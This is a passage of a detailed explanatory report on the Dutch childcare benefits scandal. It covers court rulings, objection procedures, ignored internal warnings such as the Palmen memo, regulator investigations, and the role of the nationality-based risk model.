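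CBS therefore matched each affected household with an unaffected one. Both had the same origin, number of children and starting year, and a similar estimated chance of becoming a victim based on income, household type and other characteristics. In the three years after the correction, about 4% of households in each group had a protection order. CBS found no significant increase among affected families, and no separate effect for single parents, low incomes or people with a migration background.

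This is good evidence against a large average effect in those three years, but a smaller effect could have gone undetected. With about 5,000 households per group and a rate of 4%, chance can produce a difference of almost 0.8 percentage points, so 30 additional families with an order might not have stood out. CBS also did not know how large each debt was or when collection began. If a family received its first demand in 2014 and broke down under the debt in 2019, the breakdown falls outside the three years. The comparison group may have contained affected parents who had not yet come forward, which would make the two groups look more alike.

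### The dispute over children in care

The Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, a government committee chaired by Hamer, reached a more damning conclusion in *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025). After speaking with children and parents and analysing case files, it concluded that the wrongful reclaims had played a large part in the families' problems and hence in the out-of-home placements. CBS had decided not to share its data with the committee.

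The two studies can be reconciled because they asked different questions. CBS asked whether affected families had more protection orders than similar families, while the committee asked what had happened in families whose children went into care. Debt and stress can contribute to a placement even if similar families have as many placements for other reasons. The files can show that a debt troubled a family, but not whether the child would have stayed at home without the debt.

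The number of children is uncertain too. An official count in 2022 found that 1,675 children of affected parents had gone into care between 2015 and 2021. Nieuws.nl's *Excuses aan uithuisgeplaatste kinderen toeslagen in januari* (2026) mentions more than 2,000, and EenVandaag's *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing* (2026) cites recent estimates of almost 5,000. The official count rose as more parents came forward and another year of data became available. It includes every placed child of an affected parent, whatever the reason for the placement.

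In September 2026 the cabinet announced that it would apologise to these children in January and start reassessing their files at the request of parents and young people. A few weeks before December, about 300 children gave the lower house a letter asking for such a reassessment. One of them, a 16-year-old who had spent several months in care with her sister in 2024, told EenVandaag that she wanted to know whether the reason for the placement had been right.

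Researchers at the University of Groningen have had a plan for the reassessments since 2022, but the government has not approved it. Claudia van Bruggen, the state secretary for Justice and Security, was instead considering a trial of a small number of files in 2027, giving priority to cases that are still open. She argued that the government had to put the work out to tender and first settle the legal framework and protect the children's privacy. Elianne Zijlstra, a Groningen professor who wants to carry out the reassessments, objected that the government could not offer them to only some of the children after their trust in it had already broken down.

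## Why objections, courts and outside supervisors did not correct the system

Parents who thought Toeslagen had wronged them could object to the decision, go to court or complain to the National Ombudsman. Some did all three and won, but for years each win helped only that family and did not change the rule used against them.

### Few parents objected

The risk model selected almost 93,000 applications for manual review. These reviews led to 3,700 objections and 334 court appeals, according to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*. Reviewers lowered or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of the cases, which is roughly sixteen cases for every objection. These figures cover childcare and rent benefit together, and parents with childcare benefit probably objected more often because more money was at stake.

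In the study's sample of 600 childcare files selected by the model, 67 applicants had objected or asked for a review, and 46 of them succeeded. The sample contained 100 files for each outcome, so the 11% objection rate and the two-thirds success rate do not hold for all reviews. Of the 100 applicants whose benefit was stopped, 30 objected and 21 succeeded, compared with four objections and one success among the 100 whose benefit was reduced by less than 45%. People tend to object when they have lost a lot and can prove their case, so the success rate does not show what share of Toeslagen's decisions were mistaken or how many of the parents who did not object would have won.

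Parents stayed silent partly because they did not know what they had done wrong. Cooijmans, a judge who heard childcare benefit cases in Rotterdam until 2016, said so under oath, as recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor* (2023). Toeslagen did not explain it to them either. Parents could complain only through a call centre. The *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, reports that staff apparently had internal instructions from 2013 not to help the parents concerned.

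Parents also had little legal help. According to *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), the Council of State's review of its own part in the affair, subsidised legal aid was available for court cases but not for objections. A later government letter to the Tweede Kamer discusses how officials assessed applications for aid with objections, so such aid may not have been ruled out entirely. Many parents came to court without a lawyer even when they could have had a subsidised one.

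For each year, Toeslagen made separate decisions on the advance, the final entitlement, the reclaim and the payment plan. A parent had to contest every one of them, because the law treats an unchallenged decision as lawful. Someone who won the case about 2013 but missed the deadline for 2014 still owed the money for 2014.

### Slow answers and thin files

By law, Toeslagen had at most twelve weeks after the objection period to decide on an objection. Cooijmans, speaking from memory, thought it had taken at least half a year and possibly a full year. Meanwhile, parents received no advances and were already supposed to be repaying earlier ones.

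The objection stage was a good time to correct small mistakes. Cooijmans had seen Toeslagen set a benefit to zero because the contract lacked the child's address or postcode, although nobody disputed that the child lived at home and had gone to the childminder. Toeslagen did not accept contracts that parents completed afterwards. As he understood it, Toeslagen used the contract to check whether the care had taken place as agreed, and a contract completed later could be made to match any claim. That concern was reasonable, but a missing hourly rate could also have been found on a year's invoices. In his experience, nobody checked the invoices until the judges asked.

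Toeslagen should normally have invited the parent to a hearing before deciding on an objection, but the Raad van State found that such hearings were exceptional. The files that reached Cooijmans were often thick because they contained decisions about several years, but they held very little about the decision in dispute.

The judge routinely asked Toeslagen's representatives whether they thought the parents had committed fraud. They always answered that they had no reason to think so and that the decision was not about fraud. Ministers had demanded stricter checks to stop fraudsters, but in his courtroom Toeslagen was defending the loss of a whole year's benefit over an incomplete form.

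### What a successful objection could have taught the model

It remains unknown whether analysts ever corrected a training label after a parent won an objection. The 2024 file study does not mention it, and neither do the ministry's letters about the model.

Even if analysts had corrected the labels, the effect would have been small. Reviewers lowered or stopped the benefit in about 60,000 of the selected applications. If all 3,700 objections had succeeded, about 6% of those outcomes would have changed. Objections staff applied the same all-or-nothing rule as the reviewers, so a parent with a small unpaid bill would usually have lost again, and the label would have stayed "incorrect". Toeslagen needed a different rule to get better labels, and only a court or the legislature could force it to adopt one.

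### How the Council of State came to uphold the rule

Many appeals to the district courts ended before a judge considered the substance. Judges had to reject appeals when parents did not pay the court fee or submit their grounds in time. Schuurmans (2021), a professor of administrative law in Leiden, was shocked to read that 21.2% of the appeals had been withdrawn before the hearing. Some parents may have withdrawn because they had received what they wanted, and others because they had given up.

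The next step was the Council of State, which received 1,875 childcare benefit cases between 2008 and 2020. About 1,000 of its rulings were about decisions to set the benefit to zero. In the earliest of these cases, from 2011 and 2012, the parents could prove little or nothing. One family could account for only €1,600 of the €60,000 it had received. The Childcare Act did not specify what should happen in such a case, so the judges accepted Toeslagen's all-or-nothing reading.

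That outcome was reasonable for the family with €1,600, but the judges made it a general rule after seeing relatively few cases. From late 2012 they also applied it to parents who had proved part of their costs. By then Toeslagen usually paid the advance straight to the nursery or agency, and disputes were mostly about the parents' own contribution.

Toeslagen argued that if it reclaimed only the unpaid contribution, parents would have no incentive to pay it, since the chance of being caught was small. The Raad van State's averages for 2019 support this argument. Childcare cost €6,500 per recipient, of which the benefit covered €4,700 and the parent paid €1,800. A parent who secretly skipped the contribution saved €1,800. Under a proportional correction, a parent who was caught would have to repay about €1,300, and so would still have saved money.

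But the all-or-nothing rule did little to deter this average parent either. Being caught cost €4,700, so cheating was profitable as long as the chance of being caught was below 38%. The threat was greater for poorer families, who contributed less and stood to lose more. The rule also hurt these families most when the shortfall was an accident. A fine for deliberate evasion would have dealt with cheats without ruining parents who had lost a receipt.

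The judges were also aware of the political mood. Participants in the Council's internal discussions recalled that the debate at the time had been about preventing abuse. The lower house had rejected hardship clauses when it passed the law, and in 2014 it voted down a request to investigate how harsh the reclaims were. To judges inclined to respect the legislature, this looked like confirmation that it wanted the law applied strictly.

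### The letter from Rotterdam

Most district courts initially saw little reason to doubt Toeslagen. In the courts' own later review, judges remembered cases from 2010 to 2013 in which parents had no proof of payment or written contract, and some judges had suspected deliberate abuse.

The Rotterdam court found it disproportionate to take away the entire benefit over small shortcomings, because Toeslagen had not alleged bad faith and nothing in the file suggested it. According to the Venice Commission, Toeslagen appealed when parents won in a lower court, and the Council of State confirmed the all-or-nothing rule.

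The Rotterdam judges also set out their objections in a letter to the Council of State. Judges from both levels of court discussed the letter at an informal meeting in February 2014, and the Council then discussed it internally but kept the rule. The Council never answered the letter, and its rulings did not address the Rotterdam arguments. It now calls this a missed opportunity.

This was the clearest warning the Council received from inside the legal system, five and a half years before it changed course. The Council held intensive internal discussions about the rule in 2014 and again in 2016. Some participants later said that they had found it hard to raise their discomfort with the outcomes of individual cases, and that colleagues had heavily stressed the need for consistent rulings.

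The Council softened the rule in limited ways instead. In June 2016 it limited reclaims to five years back and ruled that rounding differences did not count as unpaid costs. In March 2017 it ruled that Toeslagen had unlawfully stopped payments in CAF 11, the investigation into a childminding agency's customers. It also encouraged settlements, and from 2015 the parties settled around a hundred cases, about a tenth of those over benefits set to zero.

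A settlement could give a family a fair result, but it also removed a case that might have forced the judges to reconsider the rule. The Council kept no record of settlements and did not tell the lower courts about them. District judges therefore kept following a strict rule without knowing how often the highest court was helping parents avoid it.

### What the judges could not see

The judges who ruled on the benefit had no authority over how the tax authority collected the debt, which was a matter for the civil courts. When they asked what a reclaim would mean for a family, Toeslagen's representatives always cited the affordable 24-month payment plan, which was open to parents who had not acted with intent or gross negligence. This convinced the judges that families could manage the consequences.

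Repayment plans could still be too expensive for parents because the tax authority ignored certain debts when it calculated what they could afford. Officials also refused plans in thousands of cases under the exception for intent or gross negligence. In July 2018 the Council of State ruled that reclaiming a mother's benefit did not interfere with her right to family life under the European Convention on Human Rights (annotated in Barkhuysen and Van Emmerik, 2019).

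Toeslagen also controlled the case files. The Venice Commission notes that Toeslagen seems to have withheld general instructions from the files it gave to the courts. In July 2019 the Rotterdam court ordered it to give a parent their complete file. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2019), the state secretary explained that Toeslagen had appealed against that part of the ruling because the file contained private information about other people. Their privacy is a legitimate concern, but the appeal made the parent wait longer for evidence.

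The Raad van State says that parents did not complain about risk profiles, the use of nationality or blacklists in their appeals. They could hardly have done so, because they did not know how Toeslagen had selected them. In November 2021 the chair of the data protection authority nevertheless accused the Raad van State of discrimination, according to DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021).

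### The reversal of 23 October 2019

The Council replaced the all-or-nothing rule with a test of proportionality in two rulings on the same day, the first about entitlement and the second about reclaims. In the text annotated by Drahmann and Jongkind (2020), the judges explained that the many cases before them had gradually shown how serious the financial consequences were. They also cited reports in which the National Ombudsman and the WRR, the government's scientific council, had warned that vulnerable people could not always cope with what the state asked of them.

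The Council later said that parents' shortcomings became smaller over time, until the punishment was clearly out of proportion to them, but its own examples only partly fit this account.

| Date of ruling | Benefit for the year | Amount not accounted for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2011 | €60,000 | €58,400 | 97.4% |
| June 2016 | €9,589 | €296 | 3.1% |
| January 2018 | €17,061 | €190 | 1.1% |
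| February 2019 | €13,180 | €5,054 | 38.3% |
| October 2019 (benefit for 2014) | €15,937 | €2,174 | 13.6% |
| October 2019 (benefit for 2015) | €15,937 | €8,016 | 50.3% |

In one of the two October rulings, the judges found room for proportionality even though the parents could not account for half of their 2015 benefit. They could have done the same in January 2018 for the parent with the €190 gap. The difference by October was that the judges knew more about the consequences and there was more public criticism.

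The rulings had an immediate effect. The government told the Tweede Kamer that the first ruling matched the proportional approach it wanted to introduce. Toeslagen could reopen old cases, and in 2020 the Council dealt with only nine childcare benefit cases, six of which were withdrawn. Civil courts in Rotterdam and Overijssel later held that the state had acted unlawfully because the state could not show that Toeslagen had taken enough account of proportionality and other principles of good administration. The government accepted the Rotterdam judgment but only part of the Overijssel judgment.

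### The Council's apology and the Venice Commission

In November 2021 the Council concluded that it could and should have changed course earlier, and apologised to the parents. It described its early interpretation of the law as a trap of its own making. For years it had believed that the articles left no room for proportionality, until it interpreted the same articles differently.

The Council's review describes the outcome frankly but explains the cause less clearly. The Council conducted the research itself and found no single explanation for why the change took until 2019. An external committee that supervised the work had pressed the Council to examine its own culture. The committee wrote that the interviews gave no sharp insight into that culture, and that it could not tell how persistently the interviewers had asked about it. The Council also noted that legal scholars had published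 no criticism before October 2019. Most of those who have written about the issue since then think the Council's reading of the law was wrong.

A month earlier, the Venice Commission had published an opinion requested by the speaker of the lower house. It found serious and systemic shortcomings involving all branches of government. It also considered the Netherlands a well-functioning state whose rule of law mechanisms had eventually worked, according to the Council of Europe's summary, *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021).

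Among other things, it recommended a way for judges to alert the government and parliament to laws that keep causing problems. It also suggested reconsidering article 120 of the constitution, which forbids courts to test acts of parliament against the constitution. The first proposal addresses a real gap, but the second would probably have mattered less here, because the Council abandoned the all-or-nothing rule without any new power.

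Critics found the opinion too mild. Verfassungsblog's *Grinding the Orange Axe* (2021), an article on a constitutional law site, called it evasive and hesitant about Dutch customs. The word "eventually" covers about eight years, since the Council first accepted the strict rule in 2011 and dropped it in 2019. Parents who had to repay during that time and waited years for their cases to be reopened would have had little reason to agree that the mechanisms worked.

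### The Ombudsman's 232 families

Complaining to the National Ombudsman was easier than going to court because it was free and required no legal arguments. His August 2017 report concerned 232 families in the CAF 11 case whose benefits Toeslagen had abruptly stopped. He found the treatment disproportionately harsh and recommended compensation.

The Ombudsman's recommendations are not binding. The Venice Commission records that the state did not actively offer these parents compensation, so they had to apply for damages themselves. This meant starting another procedure against the organisation that had wrongly stopped their money.

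The Ombudsman's report did not change the Council of State's course either. The Council had already ruled for parents in this group in March 2017, and it now thinks this is why it did not at first think the criticism applied to it. This is understandable for the criticism of the sudden stops, but the report also described what the reclaims did to families, and the Council was still upholding reclaims in other cases.

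Toeslagen kept fighting the CAF 11 parents in court. The tax news site Nextens reported that in one case it refused the benefit for all of 2013, citing a payment gap of €115. The Council heard the case in October 2018, and Toeslagen promised to look at the bank statements again. According to questions submitted to the Tweede Kamer (2019), the judge had concluded that Toeslagen could do this within two weeks. Toeslagen stuck to its refusal. On 24 April 2019 the Council overturned the decisions for 2013 and 2014 and awarded the parent damages, five years after Toeslagen decided to stop the payments.

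After a ruling in favour of one of these families, the Ombudsman again asked state secretary Menno Snel to find a solution for the whole group, Nextens reported. The Ombudsman had made the same recommendation in 2017.

### The wrong answer to the privacy regulator

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens came closest of the outside bodies to examining the model. In April 2017 it received a tip that Toeslagen kept Dutch applicants' second nationalities in spreadsheets and might be using nationality to decide whom to check. It received a similar tip in July.

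In response to questions from the regulator, the tax authority said in July 2017 that it had no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants and denied using nationality to select applicants for extra checks. Both statements were wrong. Toeslagen still had the second nationalities of 1.4 million people on record in 2018, according to Nextens, and nationality remained an indicator in the childcare model until October of that year.

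Toeslagen's director corrected the answers in April 2019, 21 months after they were given. That month the regulator went to Toeslagen's office in Utrecht, demanded documents, questioned employees and looked at the computer systems. It visited again in January 2020. In total, it demanded written information four times. It published its report in July 2020, more than three years after the first tip.

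The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens investigated the tax authority as an organisation, not individual officials, so its report does not establish whether anyone lied. The officials who drafted the first letter may not have known what was in the model. But Aleid Wolfsen, the regulator's chair, said that the tax authority had misled his staff several times and had not always told the truth straight away. He had threatened it with fines, and its attitude improved only after new state secretaries took office and the senior officials were replaced.

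A regulator that relies on written answers learns only what the organisation knows about itself and is willing to admit. When Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens inspected the systems, it could check the facts directly. An inspection in 2017 would have found the nationality indicator while Toeslagen was still using it.

### Members of parliament and journalists

Parliament had encouraged the strict policy, and in 2014 a majority refused to investigate its effects. Effective pressure eventually came from a few individual members. The best known were Pieter Omtzigt, a Christian Democrat whose party was in government from 2017, and Renske Leijten of the opposition Socialist Party. Farid Azarkan of the party Denk also asked questions about the affair.

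According to the Venice Commission, the parents' lawyers worked hard to get media attention, and the coverage led to more questions from the Ombudsman and members of parliament. The lawyers had the families' files, journalists could reach the public, and members of parliament could demand a reply from the state secretary.

Members of parliament asked why the parent in the ruling over the €115 gap had been forced to litigate all the way to the highest court, against the state's own lawyer. Nine days after the ruling, the state secretary's legal adviser sent him a memo about it, with draft answers to Omtzigt's questions (Ministerie van Financiën, *Notitie n.a.v. uitspraak Raad van State over kinderopvangtoeslag*, 2019). Parliamentary questions had brought a single family's case to the politician in charge, which hundreds of objections and court cases had failed to do.

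The problem extended beyond CAF 11. In answers to the Tweede Kamer, the state secretary confirmed that Toeslagen had admitted at a Rotterdam hearing in July 2019 to unlawfully stopping another parent's advance. Toeslagen had reassessed that file more generously because of the attention CAF 11 had received, but other parents with similar files had no guarantee of a reassessment.

Even members of parliament struggled to get documents. In October 2020 they received an internal legal memo from 2017 with its most important passages blacked out. They did not get the full text until December, after the parliamentary committee had questioned ministers and officials under oath.

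## Why warnings from inside the tax authority failed

Officials at both ministries knew years before the scandal became public that reclaiming a whole year's benefit could ruin a family. Several told their managers or ministers, and some proposed a solution. The 2020 Tweede Kamer inquiry documented most of the warnings below.

| Date | From | To | Warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | The state's lawyer | Toeslagen | It could lower the benefit instead of cancelling it, and should assess each case | Toeslagen chose to cancel |
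| Late 2012 | Officials | Weekers (Finance) | Do not reclaim all years from parents at the agency De Appelbloesem | Officials reversed their advice after a court ruling |
| Early 2013 | Officials | Asscher (Social Affairs) | These parents face high repayments | Asscher did not ask further |
| August 2013 | Social Affairs officials | Asscher | A full reclaim is a very heavy penalty for parents who did not know that "free childcare" was illegal | The rule stayed |
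| Late 2014 | Tax officials | Wiebes (Finance) and Social Affairs | Reclaim only the contribution that parents did not pay | The proposal lapsed in 2015 |
| March 2017 | Sandra Palmen | Toeslagen's managers | Compensate the parents in CAF 11 | Talks with the parents' lawyer failed |
| February 2018 | Officials | Snel (Finance) | People accused of intent or gross negligence may have to live on a subsistence income for many years | Toeslagen told parents they could ask it to stop deducting debts from current childcare benefit |

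### The early warnings

In 2009 Toeslagen asked whether it could cancel the benefit of parents who had not paid their own contribution. The state's lawyer thought the law left room for a partial award, but he said a strict reading, under which these parents would get nothing, could also be argued. Toeslagen regarded the parents as fraudsters, so it chose the strict reading and asked the courts to confirm it. It is unclear who made that decision.

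In late 2012 Weekers wanted to be more lenient than his officials. They advised against reclaiming all years, partly because they expected bad publicity, while he wanted parents to pay only the contribution they had skipped. On 19 December the Council of State upheld a full reclaim, and Weekers accepted his officials' advice that the law left him no other option. He could still have proposed to change the law. Senior officials from both ministries discussed new rules in the first half of 2013, but they never gave their ministers a concrete proposal to end the all-or-nothing rule.

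The tax authority came closest to getting the rule changed in late 2014, after a case known as De Parel. Its officials told Wiebes that the rule could cause parents severe financial problems and proposed collecting only the unpaid contribution. The low-income family in the earlier example would then have owed €500 instead of €18,000. Wiebes agreed and offered to speak to Asscher if the two ministries' officials could not settle it themselves. In 2015 it became clear that the officials at Social Affairs did not want the change. Wiebes forgot his offer, and his own officials did not remind him of it.

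Asscher had also heard about the tax authority's concerns in late 2014, but nobody told him how many parents the rule affected. He was mainly working on the quality of childcare and on a plan to pay childcare providers directly, which would have spared parents most large repayments. The prospect of a new system may have made fixing the old one seem less urgent. In April 2018 his successor for childcare, state secretary Tamara van Ark, dropped the plan at Snel's urging.

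### A legal specialist at Toeslagen

Sandra Palmen moved from the traditional part of the tax authority to Toeslagen in September 2016 as its first *vaktechnisch coördinator*, responsible for the legal and professional quality of its work. According to PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het ‘memo-Palmen’* (2021), most jobs at Toeslagen required only a basic vocational qualification, and the teams handling files had almost no specialist legal knowledge. Palmen had to build up that expertise and advise colleagues on complex cases.

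At first she worked between the management team and Toeslagen's four divisions, with one manager as her contact. Around the end of 2016 the team decided to move her job into a division, where she would no longer work directly under a member of the team. She disagreed, and this was one of the reasons she left in May 2017.

Meanwhile, the National Ombudsman had announced his investigation into CAF 11. In December 2016 a member of the management team asked Palmen to look at how Toeslagen was coordinating the case and suggest any necessary improvements.

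### The memo of March 2017

Toeslagen reduced the advance of the mother in CAF 11 to zero in November 2014. A district court awarded her €7,112 in 2015, but Toeslagen appealed. The Council of State ruled in her favour on 8 March 2017, and Palmen wrote her memo two days later.

Palmen concluded that Toeslagen had acted "reprehensibly" (*laakbaar*). It had used the wrong legal basis to stop the payments, worked carelessly and unlawfully, and violated several legal principles. She asked the managers how staff could have started an investigation without work instructions, how they could have stopped 300 people's benefits in this way, and how objections could have gone unanswered for two years. The Ombudsman had asked to see the instructions, but Palmen had found no sign that any existed.

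Palmen advised Toeslagen to uphold the parents' complaints and offer them compensation in a settlement, which would also end the objections and appeals. She told the managers to review their processes and to expect severe criticism from the Ombudsman. She warned that the matter would end up with the state secretary if they did not adopt his recommendations.

She did not question the suspicion against the agency. She thought Toeslagen had spoiled a strong case by breaking the rules. Two years later, a colleague found that the investigation had been unsound from the start.

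### What the managers did with it

Palmen sent the memo on 13 March to her contact on the management team, who forwarded it to another member. That member wrote "This is going to be an exceptionally big issue!!!" and wanted the director to know as soon as possible.

The same manager also suggested changing a sentence about the decision to appeal against the 2015 judgment. Palmen had written that she had unfortunately not been involved in the decision, and added, "I would have advised against it." The new version said only that Toeslagen could or should have made a different choice. Toeslagen would have had to appeal within six weeks of the judgment, months before it had a coordinator to consult. The edit removed the only sentence from which the director could have learned that Toeslagen had made the decision without one.

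The whole management team had the memo by 14 March and discussed it briefly at an away day. The minutes mention the lost court case, several calls from the parents' lawyer and the Ombudsman, but not the memo. Nobody had sent it to the team's secretary, so it never entered the archive. The memo also had no date, addressee or signature.

The director told PwC that the memo had not really shocked him, because he already knew the outlines of the case from the Ombudsman's questions. Toeslagen had also stopped using the "soft stop" in 2016. The director did not discuss the memo with his superior, the director-general of the tax authority, because he wanted to wait for the Ombudsman's findings.

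The managers set up a working group two days later, and by 28 March staff were re-examining 48 appeals and had found many careless errors. The managers also ordered a review of how decisions were made in such cases, which produced new process charts in June 2018. But they did not follow Palmen's main advice.

Members of the working group objected that parents who signed a settlement would give up their right to appeal and might receive less than they were entitled to. They wanted to reassess each file generously, which would require parents to submit evidence again. The parents' lawyer wanted one settlement for all clients, with damages. The lawyer did not want to submit evidence again because Toeslagen had neglected earlier evidence, replied late and argued about what counted as proof.

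The two sides met on 10 April and 8 May 2017 and at one point got into an argument. Toeslagen maintained that the law did not allow a settlement for the whole group. The lawyer suspended the talks in June and resumed them after the Ombudsman's report in August. The lawyer ended them in September because Toeslagen still wanted documents from after it had stopped the benefits. Parents who had lost their childcare as a result would not have had such documents.

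The stated concern that a settlement would shortchange the parents is hard to believe, since their own lawyer was asking for one. The working group kept no minutes, and in the Tweede Kamer's *Aandachtspunten bij het PwC-rapport memo-Palmen* (2022), MPs Inge van Dijk and Pieter Omtzigt concluded that the reason for refusing a settlement was not entirely clear.

### What the ministers heard

Palmen predicted that the matter would reach the state secretary, Wiebes, and within months it did, but nobody told him about her memo. In July 2017 members of parliament asked in writing whether suddenly stopping benefits had caused parents unnecessary harm. Wiebes answered in September that there was no evidence of this, although the Ombudsman had called the treatment disproportionately harsh less than two months earlier. When he testified in 2020, he called his answer incomprehensible and idiotic.

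Snel took over in October. His officials told him that the process had gone badly but that the investigation had started on good grounds and the working method had since changed. Although Toeslagen had stopped the parents' benefits as a group, he agreed only that they could apply for damages individually.

Whether anyone above the director knew of the memo in 2017 remains disputed. In an internal email of October 2020, the manager who had led the working group wrote that the director-general and state secretary of the time had discussed the follow-up and agreed with it. The manager refused to speak to PwC, and nobody PwC interviewed confirmed the claim. PwC searched the director-general's mailbox and did not find the memo, but could not trace paper copies.

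### The memo returns in June 2019

In May 2019, after Toeslagen had lost another CAF 11 case at the Council of State, director-general Uijlenbroek asked a team leader to review the file. The team leader reported on the morning of 4 June that the investigation did not meet the standards of the tax authority's own audit manual. The records were scattered and incomplete. They did not clearly show what the investigators had done, found or concluded, and they could not justify how Toeslagen then treated the parents.

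Snel wondered whether anyone had expressed doubts earlier. An official who knew Palmen asked her, and she sent the memo the same day. Another official tried to find out whether it had circulated at the ministry in 2017. On 5 June this official asked a colleague not to pass the memo on or save it in the ministry's document system, later explaining that this was to avoid interfering with the reconstruction of the memo's route. That explanation is possible, but the request also kept the memo out of an archive that people would later search.

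Staff were also preparing fact sheets for Snel. A draft of the sixth, on what the department had known about CAF since 2013, referred to an internal memo from 2017. Two days later, staff replaced the draft with a fact sheet about the agency. PwC found no clear explanation for the change, but interviewees thought it was probably made because the memo had not reached the top officials in 2017. The government confirmed to the Tweede Kamer that no minutes of that week's meetings exist and that the lists of action points more or less served as the record.

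PwC found no evidence that Snel, Uijlenbroek or the secretary-general, the ministry's highest official, had received the memo itself. Uijlenbroek and the secretary-general did receive the draft fact sheet that mentioned it, and Uijlenbroek attended a meeting where it was discussed. The secretary-general did not remember reading it.

### Seven missed chances to find it

Van Dijk and Omtzigt list seven occasions on which the memo could have come to light but did not. They include the Ombudsman's investigation, requests from journalists and members of parliament, and the work of Donner's committee. The reasons differed:

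- In autumn 2018 IT auditors looked for documents about CAF 11 on the tax authority's shared drives. Palmen had saved the memo on her personal drive, and the auditors did not search mailboxes. One of their contacts was a manager who had received the memo by email, but this manager did not mention it.
- The government's audit service learned of the memo two days before it published its report in March 2020. It left the memo out because it considered the information already known.
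- In August 2020 Palmen herself sent the memo to the official who was collecting documents for the parliamentary inquiry. The official did not forward it, because the committee had asked for documents that had reached at least the deputy director-general.

These reasons partly contradicted each other. The auditors thought the memo was unnecessary because the top officials already knew about the problems, while the official who collected documents thought it was irrelevant because the top officials had never seen it. An investigator who asked only what had reached the top officials could not find a warning that managers had kept to themselves.

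Van Dijk and Omtzigt considered it extremely unlikely that so many people had overlooked the memo each time, and blamed the tax authority's attitude to openness. Renske Leijten, a former member of the inquiry committee, told the Tweede Kamer that a cover-up had almost succeeded. PwC's account is at least as consistent with poor archiving and narrow search criteria as with a plan to hide the memo. But by mid-October 2020, 24 employees had been sent the memo by email, and any of them who knew about the investigations could have spoken up, as Palmen did.

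The memo came out by accident when the government sent parliament documents on 14 October 2020 that included the old draft of the sixth fact sheet. Omtzigt noticed the draft's reference to an internal memo and asked for the memo the next day. State secretary Van Huffelen sent a partly blacked-out copy on 20 October. According to *Staatssecretaris stuurt interne memo Belastingdienst naar Tweede Kamer* (2020), a news item on the compensation effort, she thought the memo showed once again that critical signals from staff had received attention far too late.

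In answers to the Tweede Kamer, the government agreed that following Palmen's advice would have prevented a great deal of misery. It was more careful about who would have benefited, and mentioned the roughly 300 parents in CAF 11, just over 1% of the commonly cited figure of 26,000. A settlement in 2017 might have led other parents to make claims, but the memo did not recommend compensation beyond CAF 11.

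Palmen testified before the inquiry in November 2020 and became a member of parliament in 2023. She has been the state secretary responsible for redress since December 2024, except for about two weeks in the summer of 2025 between resigning with her party and returning as an independent.

### Why nobody changed course

The inquiry documented the effect of the court victories well, concluding that Toeslagen and the judges had reinforced each other for years. The officials' change of advice in December 2012 shows how. In March 2017, however, Toeslagen had just lost a case before the Council. The Council had only made an exception for parents whose payments Toeslagen had stopped unlawfully, so the managers could still believe that the rule itself was sound. But they could not use the rule to defend how Toeslagen had stopped the payments.

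The division between the ministries is equally well documented and best explains the failure of the 2014 proposal. The tax authority saw the damage but needed Social Affairs to change the conditions for the benefit. When Van Ark told parliament in 2018 that she would explore proportional reclaims, she did not realise that the all-or-nothing rule had prompted the idea. But the division cannot explain what happened to Palmen's memo, because Toeslagen had stopped the payments itself and could have admitted without Social Affairs that this was unlawful.

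PwC's account also confirms that legal specialists had a weak position at Toeslagen. Managers there still had legal advice, from a lawyer in 2009 and from Palmen in 2017, and both times they were free to choose a different course.

The Tweede Kamer inquiry mentions fear of financial, legal or publicity consequences as one explanation for the years of delay. The managers plausibly also feared setting a precedent when they refused a group settlement, but this is an inference, because they gave other reasons. Fear of bad publicity could also help the parents, as it did in the officials' first advice to Weekers.

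The financial target is a weaker explanation for what happened to the memo. It took staff away from handling objections, but nothing in PwC's reconstruction suggests that anyone mentioned it when discussing Palmen's advice. Compensation for 2014 would not have reduced the yield, because Toeslagen counted only advances it had not yet paid.

There is little direct evidence that staff were afraid to speak. Palmen asked a colleague to handle her memo prudently, and the inquiry praised those who had the courage to dissent. But the memo criticised the management team and was addressed to its members, and other officials warned their ministers more than once. Employees who kept quiet out of fear would have left no memo, so these cases cannot show how common fear was.

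The recipients all treated each warning as being about a single case. The inquiry called the wider problem a blind spot for the ministers. Weekers saw the problem as De Appelbloesem, Wiebes saw it as De Parel, and Snel thought until 2019 that CAF 11 was an isolated case that Toeslagen had already dealt with. Many officials also still believed that the parents in these cases had probably committed fraud, so a harsh reclaim looked less like a mistake to them.

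The inquiry found no sign that officials had told ministers about the intent or gross negligence label without being asked, which could have revealed the pattern. Snel learned the details only in autumn 2019, after members of parliament had insisted on an explanation. His officials then told him that past experience suggested the label was the reason for refusing about two thirds of requests for a personal payment plan. Another memo, about €192 million in outstanding debts of people with the label, never reached him. The government later estimated that officials had applied the label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. By the standards of 2020, it was unjustified in 94% of a sample of these cases.

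## How much of the harm came from the algorithm

Toeslagen was already cancelling whole years of childcare benefit when it began using the risk model in April 2013. It stopped the model's monthly selection in November 2019, a few weeks after the Council of State ended the all-or-nothing rule. Toeslagen therefore applied the strict rules for almost the whole time it used the model, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

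People who blame the model may mean that it made officials treat parents harshly, or that it determined which parents had to deal with harsh officials. The evidence for the second claim is much better.

### Four accounts of the cause

Amnesty International makes the strongest case against the model. It argues that discrimination was part of the design, because a parent without Dutch nationality got a higher risk score than an equally entitled Dutch parent. The government replied that the data protection authority had not found that officials stopped benefits because of nationality. Amnesty called this moot because it objected to the selection, which happened before any official opened the file. It argued that the selection was itself discriminatory and also made the selected parents more likely to suffer from the rigid rules and ruthless reclaiming of benefits that followed.

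Amnesty called the model a "small but important" aspect of the scandal and wrote that it was not attributing all the harm to discrimination. But it concluded that racial prejudice had motivated the tax authority, which is harder to prove. The data protection authority, which had inspected the systems, found discrimination by nationality but too little evidence of racial discrimination.

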